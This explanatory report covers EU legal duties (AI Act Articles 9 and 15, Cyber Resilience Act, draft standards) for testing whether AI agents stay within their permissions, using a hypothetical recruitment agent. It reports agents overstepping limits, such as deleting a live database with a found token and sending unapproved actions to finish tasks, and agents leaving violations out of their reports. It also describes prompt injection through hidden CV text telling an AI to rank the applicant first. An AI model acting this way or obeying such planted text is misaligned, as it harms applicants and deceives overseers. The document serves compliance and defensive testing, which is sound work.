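# Testing whether AI agents stay within their permissions and resist attack, as evidence for legal accuracy and cybersecurity duties

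## What an agent's boundary is and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases, calendars and payment systems. A person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have sent an email. A company that sells an agent therefore has to show that it stays within its permissions, both in ordinary use and when someone tries to manipulate it. In the European Union, part of this is a legal duty, chiefly under Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Testing for this requires a definition of overstepping, and agents overstep for two largely unrelated reasons.

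### How an agent works

Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email on its own, so a surrounding program gives it a list of tools, which are other programs it can request by name. The surrounding program also gives the model instructions, usually a standing text from the developer, known as the system prompt, followed by the user's task. The model's output may then contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as read a certain file or send a certain text to a certain address. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next step. This loop of reading, planning and acting continues until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or time.

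Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. They say an agent also breaks a goal into sub-tasks, works through the intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

Memory is the least reliable part. Between steps, the model keeps only what the surrounding program puts back into its text. When a task runs long, the program has to summarise or drop older material, and a rule can disappear in the process. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a secondary account, reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The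 same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, the instruction to wait was apparently lost when the program compressed the history, and the agent began deleting emails.

The developer's instructions, the user's task, the documents and the tool results all reach the model as a single stream of text. Developers label each part by its source and train models to give weight to the labels, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees that the model will treat text in the system prompt as commands and text in a document only as information.

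### A recruitment agent

Suppose an employer receives 50,000 job applications a year and buys an agent to handle them. The agent has six tools, which let it read applications, read job descriptions, rank candidates, draft emails, send emails and book interviews. It must rank candidates by the criteria in the job description, and it may send a rejection only after a recruiter has approved it. It may not access payroll or the files of any vacancy other than the one it is working on.

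Under the AI Act, the software company that developed the agent and put it on the market is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The language model inside may well come from a third company. Nannini and colleagues stress that the Act treats the model and the agent built on it as separate objects, and that different parties may be responsible for each.

The example resembles existing products. The recruitment agents in Nannini and colleagues' survey of agent types screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections, and they connect to email and an internal HR database. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a more limited pipeline. Software extracts facts from each CV, scores them against the job description and produces a shortlist, and HR staff make the final decision. An agent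 that also writes to applicants can do damage before staff see the shortlist.

### The boundary and the enforcement layer

An agent's boundary is the written set of actions it may take, data it may use and recipients it may contact for a given task. It has to be written because the agent's accounts and passwords can give it more access than the task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gives an example from software development, where a service account can cancel any job in a project while the agent's ticket covers only one pipeline. The platform will not stop the agent from cancelling a colleague's job, but nobody has authorized it to do so. Similarly, the recruitment agent's email tool can reach any address, and an account that opens the HR database may open payroll too.

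Actions that cross an agent's boundary often look helpful, which makes them easy to miss. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. Some of the seven were acts the task didn't call for, such as phoning the airport. Others involved accessing data, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. A recruitment agent that opened payroll to check whether a candidate's salary request was realistic would also be overstepping by accessing data, though the recruiter might be grateful for the help.

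A provider can write the boundary into the system prompt, where it is one more piece of text for the model to process. Or it can build an enforcement layer, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call. To enforce the rejection rule, the layer would check whether a recruiter had approved that particular email and block it if not, regardless of what the model had produced.

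An authorization layer can check only what a rule can express about a call. A rule can easily require an approval on file before a rejection, but it can't easily require honest ranking. Blocking every forbidden call also doesn't prevent every harm. In the multi-agent experiments of *Permitted but Unauthorized*, an authorization layer blocked the boundary crossings and prevented most of the harm where the task was winnable, but an agent could still put another at a disadvantage by misreporting the state of its own task.

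### Violations without an attacker

An uninstructed violation occurs when an agent crosses its boundary without being told to by its operator or an attacker. The best-known case of 2026 involves PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports founder Jer Crane's account that a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem itself. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* adds that the agent found an access token elsewhere in the system and used it to issue a deletion command. The command wiped the live database and its backups in nine seconds. The cloud provider later recovered the data and introduced a 48-hour grace period for such deletions. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

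The agent afterwards produced a written confession that attributed the deletion to a wrong guess about how far the command would reach. That may be right, but a model's explanation of its earlier output is itself more output, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

Experiments provide better evidence, and it points to something less innocent than guessing. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 workplace scenarios in which an agent could either finish its task or keep a rule, but not both. The person who could lift the rule was always away. In some runs the agent received only the task. In others the researchers added what they call persistence, which meant instructions to finish the job and up to six automatic messages telling the agent to continue whenever it stopped short. They tested 12 openly available models and averaged the results.

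| Where the rule stood | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's own instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 of these violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for going ahead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) examines the same pattern, but with performance targets in place of unfinished tasks. The agent breaks a constraint it has correctly understood, with no adversary and no instruction to break anything.

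Every scenario forced a conflict, so these percentages are not rates for everyday office work. The models also varied widely, from 1.0% to 89.7% on document rules under persistence. But the mechanism applies almost unchanged to the recruitment agent. Suppose a recruiter writes "close this vacancy today" and leaves for the weekend. The agent ranks the candidates, books the interviews and drafts 300 rejections, then finds no approval on file. The sending tool still works. If only the system prompt or a policy document forbids sending without approval, some agents will stop and report, and others will send the 300 emails because they were told to finish the task.

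Asking first would have been the obvious solution, and users do complain that agents fail to ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures in delegated work, counts 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking permission, and 81 in which it asked needlessly. In the largest category of boundary failure, with 498 cases, the agent expanded the task beyond what the user intended.

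### Violations that an attacker causes

An attack-induced violation occurs when an attacker causes an agent to cross its boundary. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when the system retrieves it in content such as a web page or an attachment. Prompt injection works because the system reads a single stream of text, as described above.

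An applicant can attack a recruitment agent by adding a line to her CV, in white one-point type at the foot of the page, that tells any AI system reading the document to rate her above all other candidates. A recruiter who opens the file sees nothing odd, but the software extracts the line with the rest of the text. The model follows it as an instruction and ranks her first. *ResumeShield* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to one condition, that untrusted text from the candidate reaches the channel meant for instructions, and treats white type and the other tricks only as ways of delivering it.

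The enforcement layer would probably allow all of this, because the agent read an application, read a job description and ranked the candidates, and each of those calls is permitted. The violation is in what the agent based the ranking on. A line telling the agent to forward other applicants' files to an outside address would be a more serious attack but easier to block, because a rule can check the recipient.

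Some job applicants hide text in their CVs to sway automated screening, though they hide instructions to the model less often than the publicity suggests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs and found such text in about 1% of them, which they consider a lower bound. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions, only lists of skills or invented experience. This trick appears in the data from 2019 onwards and was aimed at keyword search before language models did the screening. At those rates, an employer with 50,000 applications a year would receive around 500 CVs with hidden text, and perhaps 20 to 60 of them would contain instructions.

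The effect of such text on a candidate's rank depends on the other candidates. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, inserted self-promotional sentences that added no qualifications. The sentences reliably raised a candidate's rank when the CVs were of similar quality and few candidates used them. Many real shortlists meet both conditions. When quality varied, the effect was weaker on average, although a weaker candidate could occasionally overtake a stronger one.

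### Why the two need different tests

These seem to be separate problems, since the remedy for one does not fix the other. Stripping hidden text out of CVs would not prevent the 300 unapproved rejections, nor would a gentler instruction about finishing the task protect the agent from the planted line.

Uninstructed and attack-induced violations need different tests because only the second kind involves an attacker. To provoke an uninstructed violation, a tester creates awkward circumstances, such as an absent approver, a deadline or an available emergency option, and measures how often the agent exceeds its permissions. Testing for attack-induced violations requires writing hostile text and rewriting it when it fails. An average over typical inputs is of little use here, because an attacker who has found text that works will send that text. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes the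 established prompt-injection suites for testing agents against crafted attacks but overlooking agents that exceed their scope on harmless requests.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that searched the CVs) compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the pressure to overstep came either from ordinary circumstances or from a malicious injection. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and in 17.6% under injection. These figures don't establish that attackers matter less, because the injections were fixed texts, the same for every model, and a real attacker would revise them. The comparison does show that resistance to injection is not enough evidence that an agent can be trusted with its permissions.

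Security practitioners rank both dangers high. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2026 list for applications built on language models and moved "excessive agency" up from sixth place to third. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) explains excessive agency in terms of the tools, credentials and scopes that an agent can reach. It is thus a condition that determines how much damage either failure can do, not a violation in itself. The ranking is mostly opinion, since practitioners' votes made up 75% of the weight and data from 6,639 recorded incidents the rest, according to *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (Help Net Security, 2026). The article also reports that OWASP leaves risks from models that act through tools to a separate list for agents. The votes and incident data agreed on excessive agency but not on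 prompt injection, which has few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to companies' efforts to block such attacks.

### Why a test of answer quality reveals neither

A recruitment agent can have both failures and still score well on the natural test, which is to compare its rankings of past applicants with those of experienced recruiters and have someone grade its emails. If all the CVs in the test set are honest, none of them can trigger the attack. Even if one contained a planted line, misplacing a single candidate among several hundred would barely change the average. The rejection emails are courteous and go to the right people, and the grader sees their text but not the empty approval field.

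Zhang and colleagues could measure this blind spot because they judged task completion and overstepping separately. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task. Task completion was therefore almost no indication of whether an agent had stayed within its authority. GLM 5.3, one of the four models, completed about 95% of its tasks and also had the highest rates of completing them by overstepping. The tasks came from situations that had tempted agents before, so these rates don't estimate how often agents overstep in general, but this doesn't affect the comparison between all runs and completed runs.

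A tester also can't rely on the agent's own summary of its work, because Lee and colleagues found that final reports often left the violation out. To catch the unapproved rejections, the tester has to read the log of tool calls and check the outbox against the approvals. Catching the planted line requires a second ranking of the same candidates with the line removed.

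## Which legal duties apply and what they require

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent or require agents to stay within their permissions. Nannini and colleagues think legislators omitted this deliberately, so that the law would not need a new definition each time developers changed how they build AI systems. An agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system, so the Act's general duties apply to it. It is fairly easy for a provider to identify which duty covers an agent that exceeds its permissions when an attacker caused the violation. Otherwise, the provider has to argue from broader wording, and legal scholars disagree about how well that wording fits.

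### Who must comply, and from when

The Act's product requirements, including Articles 9 and 15, apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. This applies only where the product law requires a third-party assessment.

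The recruitment agent falls under Annex III. Nannini and colleagues place any agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates under point 4(a), whatever its provider calls the technology. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their work history is almost certainly profiling.

Under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general office assistant could count as high-risk even if recruitment is only one of its many possible uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) summarises the guidelines as treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from the instructions to the contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help if the same materials show that people could foreseeably use the system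 for hiring.

Most of the duties fall on the provider. The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its logs. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that the deployer's duties are too light, since the deployer often decides which tools and accounts an agent gets. In the example, the employer decides whether the agent's login for the HR database also gives access to payroll. If an employer turns a general assistant into a candidate-ranking system, the Act treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, so it has heavier duties.

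In that case, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires the original provider to hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendment also requires any company that supplies the language model or a tool inside a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give. Publicly available open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Without this information and access, the provider of the recruitment agent may be unable to find out through testing why a new version of the model has started to ignore the approval rule.

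The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same new dates for the amended Article 113 as the recitals of the adopted text.

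| Date | What begins to apply | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15, for Annex III systems | Providers, including that of the recruitment agent |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act in full | Manufacturers of products with digital elements |
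| 2 August 2028 | AI Act, Articles 9 and 15, for Annex I systems | Providers of AI in regulated products |

Under the Omnibus, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some systems have more time to comply than the table suggests. If a provider lawfully places at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it may keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The European Parliament and Council allow this only if the design stays unchanged, and any significant change brings in the full set of duties. A provider could therefore launch the recruitment agent in November 2027 and claim the exemption, but it would have to freeze the design. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model and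 add tools when customers ask for them, and it would be hard to argue that an agent with a new model and a payroll connector has the same design. The exemption will probably be more useful to makers of conventional software.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Article 15 of the AI Act has five paragraphs, one of which binds only the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 15*, a page of its AI Act service desk, contains all five below a short summary that has no legal force.

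Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in these respects throughout the system's life, but sets no numerical threshold. What is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider may therefore be able to defend an agent that occasionally ranks a candidate two places too low, but not one that occasionally forwards applicants' files to strangers. Consistency is a demanding requirement for an agent, which can take different steps on two runs of the same task. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the prevailing technical standards define consistency. Testers usually measure it by how accuracy or robustness varies over time, so a poor measure of accuracy produces a poor measure of consistency.

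Under paragraph 2, the Commission must work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. This places no duty on providers. Where no accepted benchmark exists, providers have to choose their own measures and defend them, which is why they have so much discretion at present.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also give the expected levels of robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. The provider of the recruitment agent might declare how closely the agent's rankings agree with recruiters' own, but an employer couldn't learn from that figure whether the agent sends emails without approval. If the provider's own tests have shown that the agent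 sometimes sends rejections when the approver is away, that is a known circumstance, and the provider can't easily justify leaving it out.

Paragraph 4 covers failures that occur without an attacker. The system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from contact with people or other systems. This is stronger wording than the "appropriate level" of paragraph 1. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. An enforcement layer that holds back every rejection when it cannot reach the approvals database would be a fail-safe. Providers of systems that continue learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This could happen if the recruitment agent learned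 whom to prefer from its own past shortlists.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. High-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these solutions must address attacks that corrupt the training data (data poisoning) or a pre-trained component (model poisoning), inputs crafted to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion), and attempts to extract confidential information. The paragraph also lists "model flaws", which are weaknesses that attackers may exploit, but the Act does not define the term.

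The article requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, although the official summary mentions only "measures to prevent cyber-attacks". A provider that has shown its recruitment agent ignoring 98 of 100 planted lines has evidence about prevention. It still has to show that someone would notice the other two, and that the employer could undo the rankings they distorted. Because paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, a memo asking recruiters to look out for odd CVs would probably do little on its own to meet the duty.

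### The duty to test

Article 15 describes properties that an AI system must have, but the duty to test for them is in Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

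Under Article 9(6), the provider must test a high-risk system and cannot rely on a paper assessment alone. The provider tests to find the most suitable risk management measures and to make sure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15.

Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions under Article 60, and the Omnibus extended this option to systems under Annex I. Article 60 requires, among other things, a plan that the authority has approved and, as a rule, the informed consent of the people involved. A trial of the recruitment agent on live vacancies would therefore need the applicants' consent, so most providers will prefer to use invented applicants and a copy of the mail system.

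The most important rule for agents is in Article 9(8). The provider may test at any time during development but must test before the system goes on the market, and must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand. Probabilistic thresholds suit agents because they allow for some rate of failure, but the provider must commit to that rate before seeing the results. For example, the provider of the recruitment agent might specify that, when the approver is absent, the agent may attempt an unapproved rejection in no more than one run in a thousand, and that the enforcement layer must block every such attempt. If the provider first ran the tests, found a rate of 2% and then declared 3% acceptable, it would not have followed Article 9(8), even if 3% were a defensible figure.

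The Act supplies no such figures itself. They have to come from the provider's risk assessment, or from standards once these exist.

### Where the two kinds of violation fit

The applicant with the hidden line in her CV is a third party who alters the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability, namely that the model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. She is "unauthorised" even though the employer invited her to send a CV, because that invitation did not allow her to direct the ranking. Paragraph 5 does not list prompt injection by name, but the general duty can still cover it, because the list sets out only what the measures must include. A CV with a planted line is in any case an input designed to make the model err, which the paragraph does list.

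The clause fits less well when the manipulator is a user. Suppose a recruiter types a message that gets the agent to open payroll. This is direct prompt injection, but she works for the deployer, so it is hard to call her a third party. The provider should treat the case under Article 9 as foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour.

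When the agent sends the 300 rejections without approval, to close a vacancy on time while the approver is away, no third party is involved, so paragraph 5 does not apply. The provider could instead treat the violation as a lack of consistency under paragraph 1, since the agent usually waits for approval and this time did not. But by that reasoning, an agent that never waited for approval would be perfectly consistent.

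Paragraph 4 is more relevant, because an absent approver and an instruction that conflicts with a rule are plausibly "inconsistencies" in the environment, and they arise from contact with people, as the paragraph envisages. Recital 75, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, supports this reading by describing robustness as resilience against harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour and including "unexpected situations" among the causes. But nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The email tool worked, and in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, most of the agents that broke a rule had first written it down correctly in their reasoning. A lawyer for the provider could argue that a system which understands a rule and then breaks it has suffered neither an error nor a fault, and a recital can guide the reading of a duty but cannot create one.

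Article 9 avoids this problem because it covers risks whether or not a fault caused them. Rejecting 300 people without human review puts their fundamental rights at risk, for instance if the ranking was discriminatory. The risk is foreseeable, since researchers have published experiments that demonstrate it. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate, and the provider can reduce this risk by design, with an enforcement layer that checks for an approval. The approval step is presumably also part of the human oversight that Article 14 requires, so an agent that skips it undermines the provider's compliance with that article too.

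So it is better for a provider to rely mainly on Article 9 and use paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 15 as support. But if the recruitment agent oversteps in a way that threatens nobody's health, safety or rights, such as reorganising a recruiter's calendar without being asked, Article 9 does not cover it, and the employer's remedy is in the contract.

### The dispute over Article 15

Gardhouse and colleagues think that Article 15 suits agents badly. Their main objection is that accuracy requires a standard for telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Image recognition has such a standard, because testers can compare outputs with labelled pictures, but many tasks given to agents do not. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so no single allocation is unambiguously right. They find robustness the most promising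 of the article's concepts, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. But they think the Act applies it too narrowly, to technical faults that a backup or shutdown mechanism could fix, and largely leaves out agents that pursue their goals by unintended means.

They make a similar complaint about paragraph 5. They accept that it is broad enough to cover many attacks, but the attacks it names involve tampering with data, models or inputs at particular points. An attacker who hijacks an agent may instead have it carry out a plan over several days, in steps that each look harmless. They think Article 9 only partly solves this problem, because providers cannot design mitigations for risks they did not foresee.

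Nannini and colleagues start from the other end and ask what a provider must do to comply. They hold that the existing framework already addresses the risks of agents in principle, and they derive quite specific engineering duties from it. On their reading of the cybersecurity clause, a sentence in the system prompt such as "do not delete files" is not a security control. The restriction has to sit in the interface through which the model reaches its tools. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can only read, so that no text in any email can make it send or delete. They also infer that an agent must never exceed the access rights of the user who gave it the task. (They cite the clause as Article 15(4), but in the Act as adopted it is Article 15(5).)

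The two papers disagree about whether a provider can derive a definite test from the general wording of Article 15, but they conflict less than their tone suggests. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt do not claim that the article leaves agents free of duties. Nannini's group, which does not claim that the wording is ideal, complains that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The group even concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace.

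A provider seems able to do this for boundary violations, at least if it has written the boundary down. The written boundary supplies the fixed standard that the critics find missing. Whether a recruiter had approved a rejection before the agent sent it has a definite answer, as does whether the agent opened payroll. The objection about accuracy does hold for a ranking of 400 candidates, because nobody can prove that a particular ranking is correct. The Act also does not confine robustness to backups and shutdown mechanisms, which it mentions only as one way of achieving it.

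The critics have a stronger case about violations that occur without an attacker. Nannini and colleagues justify enforcement outside the model on the grounds that prompt injection, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety training) or emergent behaviour might make a model disregard its prompt. Emergent behaviour need not involve a third party, so the cybersecurity clause on its own cannot support that part of their argument. In practice, the same enforcement layer would stop the 300 rejections whether an attacker or the model's own behaviour caused them, and a provider would be unlikely to build two. But to penalise a provider for rejections that no attacker caused, an authority would need Article 9 or a broad reading of paragraph 4, and no court has yet ruled on either.

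### What the model's provider must do

The provider of the language model inside the recruitment agent may have separate legal duties. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole Union. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and attack.

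A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires providers to examine four risks in every case: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers must also test the model within larger systems that include tools, not only with single questions. Gardhouse and colleagues also write that adhering to the Code gives providers a presumption of conformity. That appears to be wrong, because the European Parliament and Council state in a recital of the Omnibus that codes of practice do not grant one, though providers may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance.

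The agent's provider can't simply adopt these test results as its own. A test of whether a model helps to build weapons is little evidence of whether an agent built on it will respect an approval rule, and the model's provider has never seen the agent's six tools or its system prompt. But the agent's provider can expect information, because every provider of a general-purpose model must enable companies that build on it to gain a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act leaves the content of this duty vague, so a model provider might offer only high-level caveats.

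The recruitment company is unlikely to become a model provider by adjusting the model to its own needs. Nannini and colleagues report that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, the adjustment would have to use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand CVs takes far less than that.

### When an agent is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

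The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU's general law on the security of hardware and software products. It covers products "with digital elements", whether or not they contain AI, if their intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies to an agent depends on how the provider delivers it. If the employer installs a plug-in in its mail program, and the plug-in calls the provider's servers to run the model, the plug-in is a product. The servers count as part of that product because the provider designed the remote processing and the plug-in could not work without it. If recruiters only open a website, there is probably no product under that act, and any security duties for the service have to come from elsewhere. The AI Act makes no such distinction, so its Article 15 applies to both versions.

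The first duties for agents within the law's scope took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Read literally, a hidden line in a CV that demonstrably changed a ranking could therefore trigger the duty, though legislators probably did not have such cases in mind. A provider can meet the 24-hour deadline only if it notices the attack, which is another reason to test detection as well as prevention.

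The remaining requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. They include protection against unauthorised access, a small attack surface and regular security tests. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if both the system and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements. The European Parliament and Council have repeated this rule in a new Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing its effect.

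The presumption applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the level of protection Article 15 requires. A declaration that addresses passwords, encryption and updates but omits prompt injection is not enough. The presumption also does not extend to accuracy or robustness, so it does not cover the unapproved rejections. It mostly spares the provider duplicate paperwork, since the provider still has to attack its agent and record the results.

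### The draft European standards

Laws of this kind leave the technical detail to harmonised European standards. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. Providers may choose another route, but they must then justify it themselves. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for the AI Act. Among the drafts, prEN 18282 covers the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness.

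The cybersecurity draft is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) was out for public enquiry from May to July 2026. According to its cover, it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. It expressly supports Article 15(5) and covers the five kinds of attack listed there. For each kind, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, following the Act's wording. The provider must first describe the system's circumstances and assets and identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks.

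The draft goes beyond the Act's list in places. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection as separate attacks, and its definition of indirect injection fits the line planted in the CV. It also defines data poisoning to include data that a system retrieves while in use, whereas the Act mentions only training data. A provider that follows the draft would therefore find it hard to argue that prompt injection is outside Article 15.

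The draft has a separate clause on testing. It covers the points in a system's life that trigger new tests, the choice of relevant attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker) and acceptance criteria. A provider would most want the acceptance criteria, because Article 9(8) requires thresholds but doesn't specify any. However, the criteria share a single page with several other headings, which leaves little room for figures. Two of the draft's general principles also suggest that it gives few figures. One is that measures cannot eliminate all risk or guarantee protection against every attack. The other is that a provider may replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another, if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

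The draft appears to cover agents only briefly. About one of its more than fifty pages deals with threats to generative AI, including prompt injection, and no clause heading mentions agents, tools or permissions. This partly supports the critics of Article 15. But Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 version, report that it used the example of an email agent that needed permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. It also identified open-ended code execution as a risk. So the drafters did have agents in mind, even though they organised the text around older attacks.

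In early 2026, prEN 18229-2 was a confidential working draft that had not reached public enquiry. Nannini and colleagues say it covers performance metrics, testing frameworks and resilience to adversarial conditions. It refers to other standards for evaluating language and vision systems, and a separate ISO standard on classification and recommendation tasks supports it. These will help the provider of the recruitment agent measure the quality of its rankings. For uninstructed violations, it matters more whether the standard will also treat an agent exceeding its permissions as a failure of robustness, and its known scope does not settle this. A provider that cannot wait for the standard should document its own reasoning from Article 9 and paragraph 4.

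CEN and CENELEC aim to complete the set in the last quarter of 2026 and have allowed the most delayed drafts to skip a final vote if the enquiry goes well. The Commission will still have to cite each finished standard before anyone can rely on the presumption.

### Other standards and voluntary guidance

Providers can already use EN 304 223, a baseline for the security of AI models and systems from ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications. It covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. Two requirements apply directly to agents. Developers must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs, and they must test its security before release. The standard therefore comes closer to defining a boundary on permissions than anything in the wording of Article 15. But it does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because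 that depends on a citation in the Official Journal.

The same is true of ISO/IEC 27090, which is international guidance on prompt injection and on attackers who gain privileges through a chain of tools. It contains advice but no testable requirements, so a provider can use it to list threats but cannot be certified against it. Nannini and colleagues note that the ISO document, the ETSI baseline and prEN 18282 overlap, and that nobody has published a mapping between them. A provider that sells in several markets has to make its own mapping.

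In May 2026 six national cyber agencies published joint guidance on agents, "Careful Adoption". It is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of conformity with either EU law. It may still matter in a dispute, because what counts as "appropriate" under Article 15 depends partly on the state of the art, and a provider that disregarded the guidance would need a good explanation.

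## Writing the boundary down so that it can be tested

Providers have to set their failure thresholds before they test, so they first need to define a failure. The rule "the agent may help with recruitment" doesn't define one, because testers could disagree about whether looking up a candidate's current salary is help or a violation. A boundary is testable when two people who check the same log of tool calls against the same rules reach the same verdict on every call.

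### Starting from an inventory

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's foundational compliance task is to list every external action, data flow, connected system and affected person for the agent. They put this ahead of classifying the agent's architecture, because the legal duties depend on the field the agent works in, what it does and whose rights it affects.

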